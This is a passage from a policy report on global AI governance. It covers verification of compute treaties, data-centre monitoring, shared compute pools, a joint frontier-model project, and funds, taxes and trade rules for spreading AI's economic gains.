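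The pilot shows that two organisations can check a real commercial model without exchanging secrets, but a treaty would require much more. The pilot tested a finished model, whereas a large training run involves thousands of chips, and Ansari found that enclaves on AI chips did not yet support work spread across several chips. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, because they cannot inspect its lowest layers of software. Google and a testing organisation may accept that, but Chinese and American inspectors are much less likely to accept it when relying on chips from each other's country.

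*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to monitor a data centre without a processor that both sides must trust. A device at the edge of the data centre would compute a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of all data entering or leaving. The inspector would receive the hashes, which do not reveal the data, and the host would keep the originals. A splitter in the optical cable would let the host see exactly what the inspector gets. The inspector could then pick some of the hashes and ask the host to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check the data without showing it to the inspector. If the host had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random requests would have a 96% chance of exposing it.

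The device is still a design, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. It would make it hard to get the results of a forbidden computation out of the building unnoticed, but would not directly stop the computation. Other people would have to guard the building itself.

These checks cannot work at a military site if a government keeps inspectors out. Where checks are inconclusive, Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require the operator to switch the hardware off and inspectors to confirm that it stays off. A defence ministry is unlikely to agree to that for machines it depends on. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, presents verification as a way to widen cooperation between the two countries on cross-border risks. Rules that exclude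 military sites would be easier to start with, but they would cover less of the danger.

### Data centres that nobody declares

Every check described so far works only if inspectors know the building exists. Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for undeclared sites is the part of verification most likely to fail. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts (enough for roughly 10,000 H100s), mainly because their cooling equipment is visible. Smaller ones look much like other commercial buildings. This limit comes from a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. But if a state is actively hiding a site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out an undetected one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

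How much a hidden cluster matters depends on the treaty's compute threshold. At the speeds used above, 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP but only three days to reach 10^24. A licensing scheme with the higher threshold could therefore tolerate some uncertainty about sites of this size, but a ban with the lower one could not. Any fixed threshold will also need to be lowered over time, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability.

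In the late 1980s and early 1990s, IAEA inspectors in Iraq concentrated on declared facilities and missed a secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency then began to use much broader information about each state. Inspectors checking a compute agreement could similarly combine satellite images with sales records, electricity data, whistleblower reports and intelligence. Tracking new chips from the factory would also help, because a hidden stock of chips will gradually become obsolete if nobody can add to it.

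### Which mechanisms are ready

Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms by purpose and by how close they are to use. Monitoring shows how people are using compute, verification tests whether their claims are true, and enforcement restricts or penalises what they do. Some mechanisms appear more than once because a simple version is ready and a stronger one is not.

| Readiness | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
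|---|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' usage records; workload classification with cooperative operators; power monitoring; analysis of trade data | Physical inspection | Refusing cloud access; export controls; licences based on companies' own reports |
| Near-term: engineering but no new research | Classification that resists deception; customer identity checks; location checks; chip registries | Attestation with existing commercial chips | Limits on cluster size; controls on chipmaking equipment |
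| Needs research and development | Counters on the chip that measure FLOP | Attestation secure enough for a treaty; proof of training; sealed processors that monitor AI chips | Off-switches in hardware; remote disablement; licences built into chips |
| Speculative | None | Training runs that need several governments' digital signatures | Limits on networking built into chips |

Most of the tools usable now suit a government regulating its own companies. Physical inspection is the only verification mechanism in the table's top row. The tools that a multilateral treaty most needs, such as on-chip counters and proof of training, are mainly in the third row. An H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia built them for finding faults, and they would not stop an owner from changing the figures. One purpose-built design would scatter 10,000 tiny security circuits across a chip,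 taking up less than 1% of its area, but nobody has manufactured it or tested it against physical attack.

Ansari reports an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to spread. If work had begun when the taxonomy appeared in April 2026, it would finish between late 2031 and early 2034. By then it may be harder to make manufacturers include the mechanisms. Ansari thinks chipmaking could become too dispersed to enforce such a requirement, or training too easy to distribute, by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. These ratings and dates are one researcher's reading of published work, and secret projects could be further along. They still suggest that a treaty signed soon would have to rely mostly on paperwork, location checks and visits.

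Ansari suggests holding hardware to the standard that the IAEA uses for its seals, which is that tampering should leave evidence, even if it is possible. A state might be able to alter a few chips in a laboratory, but altering thousands would be slow and expensive. A weakness built into a whole production run would be more serious, so both sides have a reason to want factory inspections.

### Who controls the equipment

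The host in this example is an importing state that would not have built any of the equipment monitoring the data centre. Nvidia's planned location system, for instance, uses servers that Nvidia runs. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, warns that such systems could become infrastructure that "the Global South can use but cannot govern". The objection is strongest when the equipment can also switch chips off. The IAEA has no power to shut down a reactor remotely, but a government would take that kind of risk by running its hospitals or tax office on chips that a foreign authority could disable.

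Gomes would share control with regional authorities under bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN or Mercosur, which would carry out attestation, hear disputes and adapt the standards to local law. Smaller states could pool their experts, as they do in the regional registries that hand out internet addresses. Slowing chips down or withdrawing a licence would require digital signatures from several parties, so no government or company could do it alone. Independent auditors could read a log of every such action, and the rules would expire unless the parties renewed them.

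Shared control would make abuse harder, but if several governments must sign before anyone can restrict a chip, a few of them can block action against a real violation. The number of signatures required therefore becomes a political question. Regional authorities would need money and skilled staff, and they would still depend on the manufacturer for the chip's lowest-level software. Open standards would let them check how the equipment communicates, but not everything that happens inside it.

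Treaty designers could avoid part of the problem by separating measurement from the power to switch chips off. Gomes's proposed starting rules include a signed record of every training run above a set size, which does not limit what anyone may train. A host state would give up some privacy but would not have to give a foreign authority the means to stop its computers.

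## Proposals to share access to compute

More than 150 countries have no AI computing hub, according to figures from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, cited in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026). Proposals to help these countries get compute take three forms. A country can get time on machines that somebody else already runs. Neighbouring countries can buy and run a regional pool of chips together. Or a group of richer countries can combine machines, money and researchers to develop a frontier model.

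| | Time on existing machines | Regional pool | Joint frontier project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The host, or a donor who buys cloud credits | Member governments, with companies and foundations | Member governments, in money, machines, data or staff |
| Who owns the machines | The host institution or a cloud company | The members, or an operator they choose | The members, at a few core sites and in their own data centres |
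| Who gets time | Guests whom the host or donor accepts | Researchers, ministries and firms in member states | The project's developers; members get the finished model |
| Where it is most likely to break | The host or supplier withdraws | Electricity, skilled staff, uneven demand | The frontier moves too fast; the chips are American |

### Time on machines that already exist

The General Assembly's 2025 resolution left out the capacity development network that the Advisory Body had recommended, so after a call from Saudi Arabia and Kenya, some governments started the Global Network of Centres for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that 14 countries had nominated institutions by February, including Brazil, China, India, Rwanda and Slovakia. The network formally launched in Geneva on 5 July, the day before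 the first Dialogue, with members from more than 20 countries, according to HIIG (2026), a Berlin research institute and the network's first German member.

Each centre fills in an "offer sheet" of services it can provide to the others. These could include compute, since HIIG lists computing capacity, expertise, datasets and models among the things members pool. The host has already paid for its machine, keeps it, and decides who else may use it. The arrangement requires no large new budget, which is probably why the network exists while more ambitious schemes do not. But a host will usually serve its own researchers first, and it can withdraw the offer when its queue gets longer.

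The results members presented in February were about teaching, not compute. A Saudi programme that trains women in AI had 29,000 registrations in a year, and 6,000 women from 86 countries finished the 26-hour course. The organisers give a completion rate of 89%, which presumably excludes most registrants. Kenya has used the programme to train more than 300 women in its foreign ministry.

Teaching matters because free access to a remote computer is of little use to a ministry with nobody to prepare the data or check the results. The Panel made a similar point in its November 2026 brief on capacity-building. As the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises it, expertise, relevant data and effective institutions, as well as chips, help determine whether a country benefits.

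Where no public machine is available, a donor can buy computing time from a cloud company and distribute it as credits. A speaker in Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* suggested this for developing economies, along with shared clusters of GPUs, the most common type of AI chip. Credits provide access quickly because the user needs no building, power supply or import licence. But when the credits run out, the user may have built everything around one company's service. The company or its government can also cut off access sooner, as the US government did in June with foreign access to some of Anthropic's models.

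Camelli and de Mooij of New York University's Center on International Cooperation propose an AI Infrastructure Access Framework as one of six annexes to a "Global AI Governance Roadmap". Governments would negotiate and draft the roadmap through the Dialogue over two years, then send it to the General Assembly. The annex would link regional hubs, shared compute, multilingual datasets and a voluntary trust fund or credit scheme. It would also help people with poor internet connections, for example through AI services that work by text message.

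Camelli and de Mooij hoped the first Dialogue would settle the Roadmap's outline, but governments left Geneva without a negotiated text. Camelli and de Mooij's outline of the annex sets neither an amount for the fund nor a rule for dividing computing time among countries, and these would probably be the hardest points to agree on. If the fund stayed voluntary, its donors would largely decide both.

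### Regional pools

Members of a regional pool have a claim on the computers themselves, as well as on time to use them. Europe has gone furthest with this model. *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024) describes EuroHPC, a public-private consortium that pools supercomputers. The EU and the participating countries provide most of the money. Each supercomputer is located in a host country, and researchers elsewhere in Europe can apply to use it.

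Europe is building more compute capacity. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues put EU commitments at over €20 billion. The Jupiter supercomputer in Germany, with 24,000 GPUs, was already running. Alice Recoque in France was due in 2026, and five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each were due by 2027. At the H100's launch price, half a million chips would cost $17 billion, excluding buildings and power, so the gigafactories probably need substantial private funding as well.

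Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends "compute coalitions", in which interested countries pool computing resources, infrastructure and expertise so that they depend less on the United States and China. Its examples are an EU plan, a Brazilian plan that supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, and an African "AI factory" initiative that develops models in African languages and charges in local currencies.

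The label makes these examples sound more alike than they are. Brazil's is a national plan that pays for research partnerships, and of the three only the EU's is clearly a pool that several governments finance. Still, charging in local currency would be useful for any pool, because a university that pays for cloud services in dollars can lose much of its compute when its own currency falls.

According to Xinhua, participants at the Bridgetown summit proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies jointly provide a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of GPUs. The pools would serve countries with almost no computing power. The proposal still needs a definition of "basic", a host for each pool and funding. The Global Fund that Guterres has proposed might provide some of the funding.

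Another model is Gavi, which pools donors' money to buy vaccines for poorer countries. *Bridging the compute divide* (2025), a workshop plan for the UN's Internet Governance Forum (IGF), proposed a similar Global Alliance for Computational Power. A large joint order could bring lower prices and earlier delivery, which small buyers struggle to get when chips are scarce. But unlike a vaccination, which can protect a child for years after a single payment, a GPU needs electricity and technicians every day and goes out of date within a few years, so donors would be taking on a running cost.

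Money does not guarantee electricity either. Li and Mueller (2026) note in *Shared infrastructure can enable sovereign AI* that companies can plan a data centre in months but may wait years for power and land permits. In Britain the reported wait for a grid connection is eight to ten years. Regions with spare power could therefore have an advantage. The World Economic Forum mentions facilities that were still under development near Kenya's geothermal plants at Olkaria. AfICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from business groups at the Geneva Dialogue, also puts energy and connectivity first among the foundations that governments should invest in. Some of these groups' members would presumably sell that infrastructure, but the groups are right that people cannot use a cluster if they cannot connect to it.

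A shared site also raises legal questions, because a ministry's data may be stored in a neighbouring country under that country's laws. Li and Mueller suggest "digital embassies", in which the host gives special legal protection to another state's data, as Luxembourg already does for Estonia. They also suggest that members agree in advance which law applies in an emergency, who may enter the building, and how a member can leave. Without a workable exit, a country could swap dependence on an American cloud company for dependence on its neighbour. If a fault or cyberattack stops the site, every member loses its compute at once.

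A shared compute pool that owns its chips is harder to cut off than a cloud customer, because the seller cannot easily take the chips back. The pool still needs replacements and software updates, and in many cases it needs an American export licence to buy the next generation of chips.

### What 10,000 GPUs would provide

Suppose 50 countries share a pool of 10,000 H100s, and jobs keep the chips busy 70% of the time. The pool then provides

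10,000 chips × 8,760 hours × 0.7 ≈ 61 million GPU-hours a year,

or about 1.2 million for each member. That is the same as 140 chips working day and night. The whole pool would draw about 10 megawatts, and its chips would cost $340 million at their launch price.

Rental prices depend on the supplier and the length of the contract. At an assumed $2 to $4 per GPU-hour, a member's share is worth between $2.5 million and $4.9 million a year, and the pool's total output between $123 million and $245 million. The assumption is plausible because a $34,000 chip in use 70% of the time for four years costs about $1.40 per hour of use, excluding the building, electricity and staff.

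A common rule of thumb helps to show what this would buy. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

An H100 training a model at 40% of its top speed, as assumed in the earlier examples, performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. At that rate, adapting an open model with 70 billion parameters to a local language, using 10 billion tokens of text, would take about 2,900 GPU-hours.

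| Job | FLOP | GPU-hours | Cost at $2–$4 an hour | Part of one member's yearly share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting the open model | 4.2 × 10^21 | 2,900 | $5,800–$11,700 | 0.2% |
| A training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's | 3 × 10^24 | 2.1 million | $4.2–$8.3 million | 1.7 times the share |
| A training run of 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 | 69 million | $139–$278 million | 57 times the share |

A member could adapt models like this hundreds of times a year, or it could give 300 researchers about 4,000 GPU-hours each, enough to run an eight-chip server for three weeks. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the Panel's brief found that countries can adapt language models at modest cost with open models, rented compute and carefully chosen local data, and that data had the highest reuse value but attracted the least investment. Many languages do not have 10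 billion tokens of digital text, so a member might run out of text long before it ran out of GPU-hours.

Public services would use up the hours much faster. If eight chips running the same model produce 5,000 tokens a second, and an average answer takes 1,000 tokens, a member's 140 chips could give about 7.5 million answers a day. That would probably be enough for a tax helpline or for nurses in rural clinics. In a country of 50 million people, it is about one answer per person per week, and fewer in practice because most people ask during the day. AI agents would use far more because they work through many steps to finish a task.

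The pool could not support frontier development. Even if all 50 members gave up their shares for a year, they would have about 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is a little less than the largest run in the table used, and it would leave nothing for the experiments and failed attempts that come before a final run.

A fixed pool becomes more useful as algorithms improve. One member's yearly share is about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given result keeps falling sixfold a year, a share of that size could in a little over two years produce a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today, provided the better methods reach the member's researchers. This would improve access but make control harder, and one share is already above the ceiling in the draft treaty to postpone superintelligence.

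A new pool may not keep its chips busy 70% of the time. At 35%, each useful hour would cost twice as much. The World Economic Forum therefore recommends that African governments become anchor tenants (large customers that commit to using a facility from the start) and use subsidies and mixed public and private finance to reduce the risk for early investors.

### Developing a frontier model together

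A November 2025 blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues proposes a much larger project. Its 29 signatories include Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the Panel. The partners would be "AI bridge powers", which have researchers, data and compute but are too small to sustain frontier development alone. The blueprint leaves the choice of founding members to governments, though most of the machines it would rely on are in the EU.

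The economic case rests on the difference between training a model and using it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article about the blueprint, compares training to writing a book and use to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so ten partners splitting the bill equally would each pay a tenth. The cost of use grows with the number of users, and each country can run the model on its own machines for its own people.

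Members could contribute money, machines, data or staff. In return, they might all receive a licence to the models, or licences in proportion to their contributions. They would also have to agree on voting rights. The project would have a few core sites, with some of the work spread over national data centres. France's supercomputing agency and the University of Bristol are developing federated learning, a technique for this in which several sites train a shared model while each keeps its own data. Abecassis and colleagues accept that concentrating the chips in one place would still give better performance.

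They project the hardware cost of a leading project as follows:

| Projected cost | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| One leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

The projections start from the estimated costs of two Grok models and assume that training costs grow 2.4-fold a year and cluster costs 1.9-fold. They leave out researchers' pay, and a leading laboratory may do several such projects a year. Abecassis and colleagues warn that the method is unreliable and note that Anthropic's chief executive once expected training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. Anthropic's recent disclosure suggests lower costs, because most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, an amount that would cost less than $280 million at the rental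 prices assumed above. A final training run may therefore cost less than the blueprint suggests, but the research leading up to it also needs a lot of compute.

One objection is that the partners could not keep pace. In October 2025, the known clusters in the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to 79,000 H100s, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. American companies were expected to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure that year, while the EU had committed €20 billion over several years. Abecassis and colleagues think that existing and planned capacity could probably produce frontier models within a few years, but that keeping up afterwards would probably take "significantly more investments".

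They propose that the partners bet on better algorithms and on reliability, which they think hospitals, banks and governments will pay for, rather than try to match American spending. They cite DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France as evidence that clever design can make up for a smaller budget, but describe both companies' results as below the frontier. The two examples therefore mainly show that a cheaper laboratory can follow close behind the leaders. Any new method the partners published would also help richer rivals, who could apply it with more chips.

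Recruiting researchers might be harder than raising money. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This figure overstates the available talent, because it includes people born in Europe or India who have spent their careers in California. The blueprint cites Meta as a company that had plenty of compute and data but struggled to reach the frontier without enough leading researchers. The partners would need to offer high salaries and decide quickly, which intergovernmental projects are not known for doing.

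The partners would also depend on the United States, the country they were trying to catch up with. The blueprint assumes continued access to American chips, but the US government might hesitate to license hundreds of thousands of them for a project meant to reduce reliance on American AI. The partners could begin by renting compute from foreign companies, but Abecassis and colleagues advise against renting for long because the owner could cut off the service or tamper with the model. Making their own chips would require a separate investment that the cost projections do not include.

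A cheaper alternative is to use other developers' open models. According to figures in the blueprint, these trail the best closed models by three months in some abilities and by more than six months overall. If the gap stays that small, spending billions to close it is hard to justify. Abecassis and colleagues reply that governments may forbid the release of open models once these become dangerous enough, and partners that had relied on them would then have no substitute. This is their best argument for the joint project, which would serve as insurance against such a ban.

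Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) proposes a similar laboratory with private partners. The title refers to the aircraft maker that European governments set up to compete with Boeing. Public AI says it is working with partners on the first steps. Airbus took about three decades to catch up with Boeing, and airliners stay in service much longer than AI models.

A joint laboratory would also need customers. To create demand for jointly developed models, ECFR's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026) recommends that G7 governments adopt common rules for buying AI, with minimum standards for transparency, auditing and the ability to move data to another supplier. These rules would help a model that was easier to audit than its competitors, but the United States is also in the G7, and its companies could adapt their products to meet the same standards.

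Abecassis and colleagues argue that even a project that failed to build a frontier model would leave its members with good datasets, experienced engineers and cheaper infrastructure, but that only a model competitive with the frontier would make them less vulnerable. That condition seems too strict, because a hospital or tax office could do much of its work with a model six months behind the frontier. It would also depend less on a foreign supplier if its own government held the model and the chips it ran on.

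## Proposals to share and regulate the economic gains

Even with wider access to compute, a country can lose income to AI companies abroad. Suppose an American bank pays a call centre in Manila $1 million a year, most of which goes on wages. If the bank switches to an AI service that costs $300,000, that money goes to an American developer and its cloud supplier, and the bank keeps the other $700,000. The Philippines loses the full $1 million, including the tax on the wages, and gets nothing from the lower price because the customer is abroad. The country's outsourcing industry employed about 1.8 million people in 2024, according to its trade association.

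The result is different if a Philippine insurer replaces $1 million of clerical wages with the same service. Only $300,000 leaves the country, and the other $700,000 stays as profit or lower premiums. With a 15% tax on wages and a 25% tax on profits, the government would lose $150,000 in wage tax and gain up to $175,000 in profit tax. The country would gain overall if the former clerks found new jobs paying more than $300,000 in total. States that export services AI can perform are therefore more exposed to losses from AI than states that only buy it.

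### How large the gap between countries could be

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper subtitled "Mind the Gap", estimated what AI would add to each region's output over ten years. They started with an assumed productivity gain for the United States and scaled it for every other region:

regional gain = US gain × (preparedness × exposure) ÷ (US preparedness × US exposure) × access

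Exposure is the share of workers in occupations that overlap heavily with what AI can do. Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access is 1 where a region can get AI technology freely and lower where it cannot. In the sector that covers construction and most local services, the United States scores 0.67 for exposure and 0.77 for preparedness, while low-income countries score 0.47 and 0.35. Their productivity gain in that sector is therefore about a third of the US gain, even with full access.

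Economists disagree widely about how much AI will raise productivity, so Cerutti and colleagues used a low case, with an American productivity gain of 1.5% over the decade, and a high case, with a gain of 4.3%. They then ran both through the IMF's model of the world economy, which adds the effects of trade and investment.

| Region | GDP gain after ten years, low case | GDP gain after ten years, high case | Share of world GDP |
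|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% | 25.1% |
| Other advanced economies | 1.6% | 4.7% | 17.4% |
| EU and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% | 18.2% |
| China | 1.2% | 3.5% | 16.8% |
| Emerging economies, mainly in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 1.1% | 3.2% | 7.1% |
| Emerging economies, mainly in Asia, and Russia | 1.0% | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
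| Rest of the world, mainly low-income | 0.7% | 2.2% | 5.5% |

In the high case, the United States would receive about a third of the world's extra output, weighted by the size of each economy, and the last two groups together would receive about 4%. If poorer countries other than China had only half the access, their gains would shrink by about one percentage point on average, and the American gain would be more than three times that of low-income countries. Raising each poorer country's preparedness to the level of the best-prepared country in its group would narrow the gap but not close it.

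Every region gains in these simulations, partly because the model leaves out foreign ownership and unemployment. In the model, profits cannot flow to a parent company abroad, and the call-centre worker always finds another job. The gap in the table comes from differences in how well countries can use AI. Spending on skills and infrastructure would address that gap, while a tax on AI companies would mainly address the profit flows that the model omits. The figures also rest on what economists expected of AI in early 2025, and the technology has advanced considerably since.

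Later work has not settled the size of the effect. The WTO's World Trade Report for 2025 projected that, if current gaps persist, AI could raise incomes by 14% in high-income countries and 8% in low-income ones by 2040. The gain in low-income countries could reach about 15% if poorer countries halved their gap in digital infrastructure and adopted AI more widely. *Global economic and financial implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), which IMF staff published in April, draws lessons from a scenario-planning exercise, a method suited to questions where a single forecast would be misleading.

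### A global fund for AI

According to GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI*, the Advisory Body's 2024 version of the fund would collect donations from governments and private groups and spend them in countries with few resources for AI. The body's members wanted to "put a floor under the AI divide" by giving every country a minimum of compute, data, models and skills. The Global Digital Compact then asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options", according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9* page, so a compulsory levy was outside his brief.

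The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which Guterres released in July, proposes a fund that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion. It would concentrate on countries with hardly any AI expertise or infrastructure, which private investors avoid because the returns are too low. Over two to four years, the fund would help these countries write national strategies, train people and acquire basic compute. If 50 countries shared $3 billion equally, each would get $60 million. That could pay for training, datasets and a small computing cluster, but it would not replace much lost income.

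Governments and philanthropies would provide most of the money. The report suggests several ways to add to it:

- **Transaction contributions.** Large technology platforms would donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. At the higher rate, it would take $6 trillion of transactions to raise $3 billion.
- **Bonds.** Governments would make binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and investors would buy bonds backed by them, as they do for Gavi's vaccine programmes. The fund could spend the money early, but donors would still have to pay it eventually.
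- **Debt swaps.** Creditors would cancel part of a country's debt if it invested the same amount in AI. A country that had been unable to make its payments anyway would receive no new cash, and could end up with a spending obligation it could not afford.

The report cites as a precedent a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. But France and other governments required airlines to collect that charge, whereas a platform that donates voluntarily can stop when its profits fall.

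After submitting the report, Guterres said in a speech published by the United Nations that he would soon consult governments and potential funders. In February 2026 he set a target of $3 billion, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026), and compared it with the revenue of a single technology company. In July he told a conference in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations, Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reported. In late November allAfrica still described the fund as a proposal, so his successor will inherit a target and a set of options but no working fund.

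Other donors have moved faster on a smaller scale. Current AI, a foundation that supports public-interest AI projects, started in February 2025 with $400 million from the French government, technology companies and philanthropies. It hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years, according to Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025). A summit on AI in Africa announced a much larger fund of $60 billion. According to the Secretary-General's report, several such announcements did not clearly identify where the money would come from. Even if the African fund covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing from the recent announcements.

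### Taxing AI where the customers are

Under most bilateral tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed presence there, such as an office or a factory. A developer in California can sell subscriptions in Nairobi without either. Regfollower, a tax news service, notes that digital technology lets more and more service providers work this way.

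Some governments have responded with digital services taxes, which apply to a company's local revenue whether or not it makes a profit. Britain charges 2% and France 3%. These two taxes mainly cover advertising, online marketplaces and, in Britain, search engines and social media, so they would probably miss most of what an AI developer earns from subscriptions and usage fees. Kenya's broader tax treats 10% of a foreign digital company's Kenyan sales as profit and taxes that at 30%, which comes to 3% of sales.

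Many countries also charge value-added tax (VAT) on digital services from abroad. The tax requires no new treaty, but business customers can usually reclaim it, so it raises little from an AI service sold mostly to companies.

The OECD tried to replace national digital taxes with a common system. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed to let the countries where customers are located tax part of the profits of the largest multinationals. The rule would apply to companies with revenue above €20 billion and a profit margin above 10%, and would reallocate a quarter of the profit above that margin. It requires a multilateral convention that cannot take effect without the United States and has not entered into force.

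The agreement's other half, a 15% minimum tax on large multinationals, is already law in dozens of countries. In January 2026 negotiators exempted groups with American parent companies from its main cross-border rules, on the grounds that the United States has its own minimum taxes. Other countries can still charge 15% on profits that such a group books locally, but a developer selling from California may book no profits in those countries.

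Developing countries have put more effort into a UN tax convention. The United Nations (2026) explained in August that negotiators are to produce a framework convention and two protocols, one on cross-border services and one on tax disputes, in nine sessions over three years. According to IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations*, Kenya has argued that existing rules cannot be fully inclusive because many countries were absent when others wrote them. The United States left the talks in February 2025.

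Negotiators released full drafts of the protocols and the convention on 20 and 21 July 2026 and discussed them in New York in August (EY, 2026). The services protocol would expand a country's right to tax services that customers there buy from abroad, according to PwC's *UN tax negotiations move from concepts to treaty text* (2026). This right could cover AI subscriptions. Governments still disagreed about how far it should go and how much of a protocol a country could opt out of. The next session was due to open in Nairobi on 30 November.

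Existing tax treaties are another obstacle. ICTD, a research centre on tax and development, lists their relationship to the new convention among the contested questions. If an old bilateral treaty took priority, a country could ratify the protocol and still be unable to tax a developer based in its treaty partner. Pinner (2026) reported in *Gov'ts Back UN Treaty's Services Protocol Covering DSTs* that many governments also want the protocol to cover digital services taxes. Covering them matters because governments often design these taxes to fall outside the treaties, which apply to taxes on income.

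### The Windfall Clause and later ideas

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, led by Cullen O'Keefe, proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020. An AI company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they became extremely large relative to the world economy. In one illustrative schedule, the company owes nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

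World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so the first threshold is about $120 billion. A company earning $200 billion would owe $800 million. One earning $2.4 trillion, or 2% of world output, would owe about $251 billion. Large payments would therefore begin only once a company had become far richer than any in history.

The delay is deliberate, because a company gives up little by signing while such profits seem unlikely, and it may gain goodwill with the public and its employees. By the same reasoning, companies will probably become less willing to sign as the profits become more likely. A company could also move profits to an affiliate that had not signed, and somebody would have to decide who received the money and enforce the promise against one of the most powerful companies in the world.

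OpenAI once had a related arrangement that capped its early investors' returns at 100 times their investment and gave anything above that to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring, and the nonprofit received a stake of about a quarter instead. The stake pays off at any level of success, not only after the extreme returns needed to reach the cap. Under both arrangements, the nonprofit's board chooses who benefits, and importing states have no claim.

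In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a "token tax", under which the government would collect perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models and redistribute it. The tax would raise money much sooner than a windfall clause. But if the American government collected it, Congress would decide whether other countries received a share.

### What one company would have paid

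In a November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter. A 1% levy on its global revenue that quarter would have raised $170 million. A country that accounted for 2% of the sales, or $340 million, and taxed them at 3% would have collected about $10 million.

The table compares these with taxes on profit. The last column shows what would have happened if the company had instead made a 20% profit margin, or $3.4 billion, in the quarter. It leaves out deductions and the finer details of each rule.

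| Rule | Who collects | With the reported loss | With a 20% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% American corporate tax | United States | $0 | $714 million |
| OECD reallocation, taxed at 25% | State with 2% of sales | $0 | $2.1 million |
| 3% tax on local sales | State with 2% of sales | $10.2 million | $10.2 million |
| 1% levy on global revenue | A global fund | $170 million | $170 million |
| Windfall Clause schedule | The clause's beneficiaries | $0 | $0 |

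The OECD figure is small because the rule reallocates only a quarter of the profit above a 10% margin, or $425 million. The state's 2% share of that is $8.5 million, which it taxes at 25%. An importing state with many customers would therefore raise much more by taxing sales, even when the developer is profitable.

A poor country with few customers could gain more from a shared levy than from its own tax. If it had 0.01% of the sales, its 3% tax would raise $51,000. If 100 developing countries shared the $170 million levy equally, it would receive $1.7 million, or 33 times as much. The state with 2% of sales, if it also qualified, would receive the same $1.7 million, well below what its own tax would raise. Importing states therefore have reason to disagree about the tax base with one another as well as with the United States.

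Voluntary contributions would raise even less. If Anthropic had donated between 0.01% and 0.05% of its revenue, the range the Secretary-General's report suggests for platform transactions, the fund would have received between $1.7 million and $8.5 million. The 1% levy would take more than four years to raise $3 billion from Anthropic alone if its sales continued at the same rate.

### Trade rules for digital services

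A government could also treat an AI service as an import and charge customs duty on it. WTO members agreed in 1998 not to charge duties on electronic transmissions and renewed the promise many times. In 2024 they set it to expire at their next ministerial conference or on 31 March 2026, whichever came first. Many countries have made the same promise in separate trade agreements, which do not depend on the WTO's deadline.

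World Trade Organization members never agreed on what their promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions covered. India and Indonesia have argued that it applies to the transmission and not to the content, so a country could still charge duty on a film or a program. An AI answer does not fit neatly into either category. A 2019 research paper by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, estimated that governments lost more than $10 billion a year in potential tariff revenue, with 95% of the loss in developing countries. OECD economists have estimated a much smaller loss and argued that VAT could replace the revenue. Duties on AI services would also be hard to collect because the services do not pass through customs.

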